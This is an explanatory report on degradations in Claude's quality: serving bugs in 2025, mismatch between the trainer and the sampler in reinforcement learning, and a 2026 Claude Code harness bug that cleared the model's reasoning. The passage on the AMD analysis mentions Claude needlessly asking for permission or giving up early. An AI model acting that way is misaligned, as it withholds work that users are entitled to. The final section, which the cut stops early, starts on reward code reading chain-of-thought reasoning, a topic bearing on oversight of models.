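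Unit tests are less obviously suited to the other two bugs. A test of the routing code could have confirmed that short requests go to ordinary servers, but the load-balancing change made the error much worse without altering the original mistake. The output corruption came from a wrong setting on live servers, which a test of the code alone might never have used. Anthropic's plan to evaluate the production systems makes more sense for faults like these.

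### The suspicion of deliberate degradation

Many users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save money or computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code quality* (2025) describes complaints on Reddit, X and YouTube, most of them from late August onwards. One user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and ignored its own plan. Some thought that Anthropic was throttling the model, and others that it had switched to a quantized version, which stores the weights with fewer digits and is cheaper to run.

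Some people doubted the complaints and blamed the users, saying that their conversations had become too long or their programs too complicated for the model. Users had made similar accusations about GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI denied making major changes to its released models, and about Claude in August 2024. Many observers concluded at the time that people were noticing flaws they had overlooked when the model was new. This history made it easier to dismiss the complaints of August 2025, even though some of them were correct.

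People had some reason to suspect that the degradation was deliberate. Underwood acknowledged in a post quoted by InfoQ that Anthropic had already struggled with capacity and reliability for much of July and August, and the company introduced stricter usage limits for Claude Code on 28 August. An angry blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), linked the limits to the drop in quality, suggesting that Anthropic had either broken something by rushing them out or reduced quality to manage the load. The post demanded the change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

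In its status notice of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades model quality because of demand or other factors. Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read this as a direct reply to claims that the company was trying to save money. Anthropic repeated the denial just as firmly in its postmortem, which also partly met the demands made in the blog post by giving routing percentages and deployment dates.

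Outsiders cannot check the denial against Anthropic's records, but the details support it. The routing error started well before the new usage limits, and it sent requests to servers meant for a more demanding product, which would be an unlikely way to save money. Producing stray Thai words and dropping the most probable tokens do not make a model cheaper to run either. The postmortem also includes embarrassing facts, such as the eight-month-old workaround, that a cover story would not have needed.

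Still, the users who suspected cost-cutting were partly right about the cause, because both the output corruption and the compiler bug involved optimisations meant to make Claude run faster. In its notice of 29 August, Anthropic said that it often changes its software to improve efficiency and always intends to keep the quality of the answers the same. In these cases the quality fell, and users could not tell a faulty optimisation from a deliberate reduction in quality.

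Some complaints remain unexplained. The blogger called Opus 4.1 "unusable" and said it lost track of a 7,000-word document after about 2,000 words. On 9 September, Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model. Three days later it announced it had found the causes of the reported problems, but the postmortem lists only one fault in Opus 4.1, which lasted from 25 to 28 August. Later complaints about the model may reflect ordinary mistakes that people were now watching for, or a fault that nobody found.

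Willison (2025) welcomed the detail in the postmortem but thought that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered. On Hacker News, one subscriber who paid $200 a month objected that the company had offered no refund or credit. Another commenter believed that the bugs were unintentional but expected future companies to be strongly tempted to serve cheaper models without announcing it. Customers can measure a service's downtime and response time and hold the provider to a contract on both, but, as the commenter pointed out, they have no comparable way to prove that its answers have become worse.

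Underwood had made a related argument in the Google podcast. Engineers who keep a service running usually commit to targets such as uptime, and some regard model quality as someone else's responsibility. Underwood thought output quality was the only target that made sense for such a service. His example was a fraud detector that runs normally but flags every payment as fraudulent, which for the business is the same as being switched off. That failure would be obvious within minutes, but Claude's were harder to measure because most answers were still good. When complaints about Claude Code returned in spring 2026, Anthropic again needed weeks to find the causes.

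## When training and sampling software disagree about probabilities

A serving fault during reinforcement learning can do lasting damage, unlike the serving faults of 2025, which did not change Claude's weights. In reinforcement learning, fast serving software called the sampler produces the model's responses, and a second program, the trainer, computes the gradients and updates the weights.

Although the training and sampling programs load the same weights, they give most tokens slightly different probabilities and a few tokens very different ones. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) gives three reasons: the programs add numbers in different orders, the sampler often stores intermediate results with fewer digits, and the two group their operations into different kernels, so they round at different points. Each program can be correct on its own, but combining them causes an error because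 the training formula assumes that the sampler chose its tokens using the trainer's probabilities.

### How a small disagreement biases training

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, changes the weights in proportion to the average of

A(y) · ∇ log π_trainer(y)

over the responses y that the sampler wrote. A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which a response's reward beats the average. The second factor is the direction that makes y more likely according to the trainer. The average is correct only if responses occur as often as π_trainer predicts.

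Suppose the next token is either "so" or "thus", and the response will earn an advantage of 1 with either word, so training should favour neither. The trainer gives each word a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives "so" 0.6 and "thus" 0.4. Each time the sampler picks "so", the update raises the score of "so" by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each time it picks "thus", the update lowers it by 0.5. These changes would cancel on average if the sampler picked both words equally often, but with its actual probabilities they average 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and training wrongly makes "so" more likely.

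Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, removes this bias by multiplying each push by the ratio

π_trainer / π_sampler

The ratio is 0.5/0.6 for "so" and 0.5/0.4 for "thus", and the average push becomes 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound as the response gets longer. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the trainer's probability is 0.1% lower than the sampler's for every token. In the second, the probabilities differ by about 1% in random directions, so the differences partly cancel.

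| Tokens in response | Ratio, always 0.1% lower | Typical factor, 1% in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2.7 |

*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapses often began with one or a few tokens whose probability was above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer, while probabilities in the rest of the response differed by about 0.001. Such a token is sampled at least 40 times as often as it would be under the trainer's probabilities. It also gets nearly the largest possible push, because the push on a chosen token's score is 1 minus its probability in the trainer.

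None of this causes an error message, because both programs return valid probabilities and the trainer can compute a gradient from any of them. Reward can rise for hundreds of steps, because most of each update still points in a useful direction. But the updates also add the bias to the weights, which then generate the next batch of responses.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even a single sampler can give different results for the same request. In the experiment with 1,000 identical requests about Richard Feynman, the most common completion appeared only 78 times.

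Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one ranks higher.

Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. But multiplying a single row on its own gave a different result from multiplying the same row as part of a larger batch. The work showed that a popular explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, does not apply when a language model computes its scores.

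The cause is the batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is. Users can't control each other's requests, so the answer to a repeated prompt appears to vary at random.

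A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Three operations needed new kernels: matrix multiplication, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest because the kernel has to split the work to run fast when the text is long and there are few requests. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 in one run and a different number of pieces in another. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, so it splits the same tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

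With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical, but sampling was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the method later the same month.

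For most chatbot users, the variation is harmless. It matters more in reinforcement learning, because a sampler that does not reproduce its own probabilities cannot exactly match the trainer's. Thinking Machines used its kernels to make the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit, then trained a model in three ways: with no correction, with importance sampling, and with the exact match. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time of a loss spike near step 318. The other two runs went smoothly.

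### The failures that researchers found in 2025

The Chinese company MiniMax ran into this problem while training a large reasoning model with an unusual attention design. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reward did not increase during training. The developers plotted each token's probability in the trainer against its probability in the sampler. The points should have fallen on a diagonal line, but many were far from it. The developers compared the two systems layer by layer and traced the mismatch to the output head, the last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. Some of the numbers entering it were very large, and the low-precision format rounded them too coarsely.

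Running the output head in 32 bits raised the correlation between the training and sampling probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward then rose. The earlier correlation had been low enough to stop the model from learning. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models with a conventional design, so a small trial run would not have revealed it.

Two months later, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the mismatch was common to the popular training libraries. With the same weights, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the trainer gave them 0. They first suspected vLLM and patched it. One problem was that vLLM could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, which reflect settings such as temperature, so a trainer that requested them received different numbers.

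Their remedy was truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its trainer probability to its sampler probability, capped at a fixed value. Without the cap, a token with a probability of 0.5 in the trainer and 0.001 in the sampler would have its update multiplied by 500 and could dominate the batch. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, training with the correction did better than normal training. Several libraries soon added it, including verl and OpenRLHF, both of which still had the averaging error at the time. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of this work, reports that the method also stabilises training when the sampler rounds its numbers much more coarsely.

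Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) blamed the mismatch on the number format in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Most developers use bf16, which uses 8 of its 16 bits for range and 7 for precision. The older fp16 format uses 5 for range and 10 for precision, so the next number after 1 is 1.00098 instead of 1.0078. Its rounding errors are about an eighth as large, which makes differences between two programs more likely to disappear. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

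To test this, they had a small reasoning model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Since the model could already solve each of these some of the time, training with a working algorithm should bring its accuracy on the set close to 100%.

In bf16, GRPO, a common algorithm, peaked at 73% accuracy in one library and 84% in another before it collapsed. Yao and colleagues' correction raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. A stricter correction, which discards a whole response if its ratio is too high, stayed stable but learned slowly and reached 95%. With fp16 in both programs, accuracy reached about 99%, even with the basic importance-sampling algorithm and no cap.

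BLOOM's developers had switched to bf16 for its wider range. Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less during reinforcement learning, because pretraining has already settled how large the model's numbers are. Trainers can also keep small gradients from rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues accept that values in very large models may still overflow.

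### Runs compared with an exact match

Reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons, such as a bad reward or too high a learning rate, so a correlation between mismatch and collapse is weak evidence that mismatch is the cause. ByteDance's *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test. The researchers built VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit, and ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM.

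One comparison used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on separate competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. The runs differed only in the sampler, so the mismatch was enough to cause the decline.

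An update should make tokens from better-than-average responses more likely and tokens from worse ones less likely. In the first ten steps of a small run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

In a GRPO run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. Estimates of the KL divergence, a common monitor, stayed almost flat for 700 steps, so they gave no warning of the drop. They compared the trainer's current probabilities with its earlier ones and did not use the sampler's probabilities.

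Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) explains one way the mismatch blocks learning. The company's engineers were testing new code on a deliberately trivial task, with a reward of minus the response length. The best policy is to end the response immediately, and any working algorithm should find it within a few steps. With a 32-bit trainer and a bf16 sampler, the model had still not learned this policy when training ended.

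The cause was an interaction between rounding differences and clipping, a safety rule in PPO and GRPO. The rule divides a token's current probability by its probability when the sampler chose it. If this ratio has already moved too far in the desired direction, often by about 20%, the token stops contributing to the update. When the training and sampling programs round differently, the ratio can pass the limit before training has changed anything, and the rule discards a useful update. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping.

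Training worked when both programs ran in 32 bits, or when the trainer used bf16 arithmetic like the sampler. Raising the precision of only one program had made the problem worse. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that higher precision is not a safe default for matching a bf16 reference. The token-selection fault in Claude also came from two steps that ran at different precisions.

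Hugging Face states that training failed exactly when the two programs used different precisions, but one of its own runs also failed with bf16 in both. That run stored its weights in bf16 and used the low learning rate. The likely reason is a separate rounding problem, described elsewhere in the article. Adding a millionth to a bf16 weight of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, so many updates have no effect.

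Clipping can also disrupt the training of large models. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of tokens in that run, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the training and sampling programs matched exactly, no tokens were clipped and the run stayed stable.

### Removing the mismatch or correcting for it

Qi and colleagues argue for removing the mismatch mainly because it can still reduce performance after training. Importance sampling corrects the gradient, but it optimises the model as the trainer computes it, while users receive answers from serving software. The best weights for one program may not be the best for the other. In their tests, the stable bf16 correction scored 34% on a mathematics competition, compared with 39% for fp16. They also estimate that the usual corrections add about 25% to the computation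 needed for training, because the trainer must process each response an extra time.

Making the probabilities match exactly takes a lot of engineering work and can slow training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every kernel call in the model's forward computation and importing vLLM's operations into the trainer. Engineers have to repeat such work for new model designs and chips. An early exact method slowed training by a factor of two to five for some newer attention designs.

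IsoExec, which Jiang built with the team behind the SkyRL library, reduces both burdens. Both programs follow a shared list of every choice that affects rounding, and IsoExec compares fingerprints of the two copies, much as TrainCheck does with weights. With IsoExec, the average training step on a 35-billion-parameter model took 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225). Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, but this is weak evidence against exact matching, because the vLLM run in ByteDance's comparison was still improving at step 50 and declined only after step 280.

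Statistical correction works with existing software, including samplers that round heavily to save money, but the size of the ratios is a problem. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the ratios in a mixture-of-experts model, where a rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change everything after it. Using the exact ratios removed the bias but raised the paper's bound on the random error of an update more than twentyfold. Capping the ratios reduces this error but restores some of the bias.

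Yu and colleagues propose a cap that varies by token. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and the trainer's odds are d times the sampler's, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is p + (1 − p)d. When d is 2, this ratio is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 but 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens, even if the odds differ by the same factor for every token. Capping d instead treats certain and uncertain tokens alike, and this gave the best average on five mathematics tests for each of three models.

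Results for the older corrections conflict. Qi and colleagues found that only the whole-response correction kept working in bf16. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the token-by-token correction prevented collapse, and that switching to fp16 was not enough. The two studies used different models and data, so both findings may be right, but a developer cannot assume that a correction that worked elsewhere will work on a new run. ByteDance's researchers found a combination of the two corrections that closely followed their exact run. They note that without such a run to compare against, choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork.

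Zhang and colleagues think both camps treat the mismatch too much as a fixed property of the software. In their runs it grew as training went on, and a learning rate ten times lower suppressed it. They also proved that the possible error in the gradient grows with the square of the response length. Their models' responses lengthened from about 1,000 tokens to over 3,000 near step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse. They therefore start lowering the learning rate when response length jumps, which kept their runs stable.

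Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two effects that earlier work often combined. One is the numerical difference between the programs. The other is lag, which occurs because many systems let the sampler keep using old weights while the trainer produces new ones. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with each effect in turn. One correction they tested, score centring, subtracts the unwanted average push, which was 0.1 in the example of "so" and "thus". The table gives the final accuracy in percent. The model started at 8.2%, and training with neither effect reached 46.5%.

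| Correction | Sampler with heavy rounding | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centring fully repaired the damage from rounding but did little about old weights. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical difference stays roughly constant, while the error from lag compounds, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next update more biased. Zhang and colleagues found instead that the numerical difference grew before a collapse at step 300, but Li and colleagues' 40 steps may be too few to show that growth.

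Old weights also limit what exact matching can achieve. Kernels that match bit for bit make two programs agree when they hold the same weights, but a system whose sampler falls behind still needs a correction or more frequent sampler updates. Li and colleagues use both, and refresh the sampler's weights when a few large ratios begin to dominate the batch.

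## Claude Code's lost reasoning in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become careless and forgetful. The cause was a bug in the harness, the software that controls what text reaches the model, and not a fault in Claude's weights or servers. The bug removed the model's own reasoning from its input.

On 23 April, Anthropic blamed the decline on three changes, which affected Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building other agents). According to a post from the company's ClaudeDevs account, quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, the fault was in the harness that these products share. Customers who connected their own software to Claude's API were not affected.

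| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate |
| Clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Coding error |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate |

The two deliberate changes worked as Anthropic intended, but it had underestimated how much they would harm the results.

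### Less effort and fewer words

Claude writes out reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more tokens. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default.

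Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. A small average loss can hide a large one on difficult tasks, which may be why the internal tests made the change look safer than it was. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box and later added reminders that users could change it, but most stayed on medium. Some may have been satisfied with it, but others had missed the announcement. One commenter on Hacker News noticed only when the quality "nosedived" and lost about a day of work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers of the desktop products could not change the setting at all.

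Anthropic added the length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. A new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before every conversation, limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline.

During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and testing the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. The company does not explain why shorter text made the code worse, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems. The text between tool calls also stays in the conversation, so a model that writes less has less text to refer back to later.

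### One session after a lunch break

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. The conversation normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which explains why it made each edit.

Processing a long conversation from the beginning takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers cache the results for a while and can reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. Once a session has been idle for too long, the server deletes the cached results and has to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. When a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens after an hour, a single message can use up a significant part of their allowance.

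Anthropic wanted to make the first request after a long break cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cache was gone, so the harness was meant to clear the old reasoning from the next request and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. But the code never switched the clearing off, so every later request in that session carried an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

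Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to speed up a program that imports customer records, then goes to lunch for 70 minutes. An invented version of the afternoon might go like this:

1. The programmer asks why the import is still slow. The harness clears the old reasoning, as intended. Claude reads the billing code and works out that billing needs the records in date order. It therefore decides not to process them in parallel and writes a faster sorting step instead.
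2. The programmer asks Claude to fix a failing test. The reasoning about date order is still the latest block, so the model receives it. Claude reasons that the test's sample file is wrong and corrects the file.
3. The programmer asks for more speed. The latest block is now the one about the sample file, so the harness discards the one about date order. Claude can read its sorting code but not the reason for it. It may process the records in parallel after all and break the billing, or read the same billing code again to find out what it already knew.

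The edits and tool results stayed in the conversation, so Claude could continue without any sign that its earlier reasoning was missing. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Sending a message while Claude was using a tool made the problem worse, because the message counted as a new turn and removed the reasoning for the task in progress.

The bug also undid the saving, because a change meant to make one request cheaper could make all the later ones expensive. Dropping a block of reasoning changes the text of the conversation, so the next request no longer matched the cache. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) estimates costs using prices of $1.50 per million tokens read from the cache and $15 per million tokens of new input. At those prices, each request in the 900,000-token conversation would cost $1.35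 with the cache and $13.50 without it. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reported that their usage limits ran out unusually fast.

### What hid the bug from Anthropic

Several reviewers, some of them people and some of them programs, checked the faulty change without noticing the error. Anthropic's unit tests, its tests of the whole product and its other automatic checks also missed it, and so did employees who used Claude Code in their daily work. The company does not describe the tests, but one that simulated an hour's pause and inspected only the next request would miss the error, because clearing the reasoning is correct at that point. To catch the error, the test would have to continue for at least two more turns.

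Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are common for some users. Willison had 11 sessions open that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. One ran only internally and changed how messages queued on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. If the display change also reached customers, it may have protected many of them from the bug. Anthropic has not published how many sessions were affected.

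The timing also made the bug harder to find. Engineers began investigating complaints in early March, about three weeks before the bug existed. When it went live, users were already complaining about the lower effort setting, and some of the new complaints must have sounded much the same. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It had promised better evaluations after the serving bugs of 2025, but a benchmark task that runs without a long pause would never trigger this bug. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

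Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers. That would remove differences such as the queuing experiment. It would help less with changes like the display change, which hid the bug in public versions too, and staff would still have to leave their sessions idle to encounter the bug. For changes that might make Claude less capable, the company promised broader evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release. It will also test every system prompt change separately on each model.

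### A newer model finds the bug

After the fix, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

The access probably mattered because the error involved how Claude Code manages a conversation, the API and the model's reasoning all at once. A reviewer who saw only the harness code would find a valid API setting and might not realise what it did to the next five requests. Anthropic is adding support for extra repositories to its review tool.

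This is encouraging but limited evidence for AI review as a safeguard. It concerns one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes contained it. Anthropic does not report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code, which would determine whether engineers read its warnings. It also does not report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, which may account for much of the newer model's success. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, three weeks after the bug.

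### What users measured

The best-known evidence from outside Anthropic is an analysis from the chipmaker AMD. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director there, posted it on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. It was possible because Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) points out that users of ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor could not do the same, since those services keep the records on their servers.

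The main measure was how many files Claude read per edit. It read 6.6 files per edit in the weeks up to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early or asking for permission needlessly had never gone off before 8 March, but went off 173 times in the next 17 days. But the script's author wrote it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier count of zero may partly reflect that nobody had yet needed to look for it.

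According to InfoQ, the symptoms in the analysis closely match Anthropic's three causes. The weekly figures show that the dates match much less well.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort (4 March) |
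| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Clearing bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline happened before the first of the three changes. The clearing bug has no distinct effect in the data, which end long before the length limit was introduced. Adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, fits the February decline better.

The early figures are shaky, though. The logs contain 1,498 requests for February and 119,341 for March, when the user went from running one to three sessions at once to sometimes running ten or more. Judging by the counts of unread files, there were only about 1,160 edits in the period before 13 February, against nearly 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. Different work could explain some of the change. Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis, which may also contain mistakes.

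The analysis blamed a feature that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because quality seemed to fall as Anthropic introduced it. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the feature changed only the display and that the reasoning still happened. That answers the charge about hidden reasoning well, but it doesn't refute the estimate that reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February, which the analysis derived from the length of a coded signature attached to each block. Cherny offered adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting as explanations for that decline, but only adaptive thinking was introduced early enough to have caused it.

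However, the Marginlab tracker, a public benchmark that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, still rated its performance as normal in early April, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that a single day's result must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. The tracker therefore had no realistic chance of detecting a 3% drop that lasted four days. It can detect a longer decline. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 drew attention in January to a significant fall of about 4% over a month.

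Other outside figures are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. TrustedSec tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but the article does not explain how the company combined these into one figure. The article also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1, so these tests show hardly any decline.

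### The charge of dismissal

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's responses than about the faults. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" anyone who raised concerns. According to Nolan, the company first implied that users were largely to blame, and later presented the changes as improvements for their benefit. Anthropic said it had announced the changes in its changelog.

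Events in early April gave the charge some support. Cherny advised people who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting, and Anthropic closed Laurenzo's GitHub report as completed. But her team had already tried the maximum effort setting without success. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had the same experience. The clearing bug was active at the time, and a higher setting would not have restored reasoning that the harness had removed.

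Cherny then read five transcripts from another user, all from sessions at high effort. He wrote in a later comment that Claude had invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, in turns where it had not reasoned at all, while turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off while the team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. Readers asked why the GitHub report was closed if the model's behaviour might be at fault. Someone replied that Cherny's two comments were five hours apart and that the transcripts were new evidence. This is a fair defence of Cherny, but it doesn't justify leaving the report closed.

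Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open, telling Fortune that the problems had "specific technical causes" and that its postmortem documented them in full. The postmortem describes the three changes in detail but does not mention adaptive thinking or the turns without reasoning. The clearing bug cannot easily explain those turns, because it deleted old reasoning but did not stop Claude from producing more. Some complaints also came after the last fix. One user told Anthropic that Claude Code had been "barely usable" in the days around the postmortem.

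Anthropic confirmed three causes of the problems users reported, and credits their reports with making the fixes possible. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the familiar theory that users were only noticing flaws they had overlooked before, which may explain some complaints.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes a more practical criticism from Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre. The postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Jethwa thought developers needed a notice during the incident that Anthropic was investigating, even before anyone knew the cause, so that they wouldn't spend those weeks rewriting their prompts.

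### Saving computing power

As in 2025, many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied it again, but admitted to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the API's recent availability at 98.95%, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%.

*The Claude Code Nerf* argues that subscription prices make quiet cuts almost inevitable. benvanik estimated that one month of heavy use would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's cloud prices, compared with $400 for the subscription. That gap is a plausible motive for lowering the default effort, but the change also made answers faster, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic wanted speed or savings more. The clearing bug is poor evidence of rationing because it made requests more expensive to process.

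The AMD analysis also tested whether reasoning was rationed by time of day, with less of it in American working hours, when demand is high. After early March, however, the estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside those hours. The analysis still concluded that the amount of reasoning depended on load, partly because the estimates varied more from hour to hour. The highest estimate, for 1 am, was based on 13 samples.

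### Later faults in 2026

For the rest of 2026, Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed another harness fault that worsened Claude Code's answers. Later incidents mostly concerned usage limits. Asianet Newsable's *Claude* describes an outage in which sub-agents, the helper processes that Claude Code starts for parts of a task, multiplied out of control and used up people's allowances within minutes. On 19 June, a different bug showed about 3% of Pro and Max subscribers an incorrect weekly limit and blocked some of them from sending messages, as ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026) reports.

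In November, Anthropic offered paying customers a free reset of their usage limits. Kiến Thức's *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí* reports that the company acknowledged several recent faults that had used up those limits faster than expected, and said it had fixed some of them. Subscribers can notice such faults more easily than lost reasoning, because the usage page shows the percentage they have used.

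## Reward code that read Claude's private reasoning

The Claude Code bug kept the model from seeing its own earlier reasoning. Anthropic also mistakenly let the code that scores Claude's work in training read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, which the company had meant to keep out of the reward. Errors of this kind affected four Claude models in 2026. The models worked normally, so users had no problems to report.

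### Why developers keep the reasoning out of the reward

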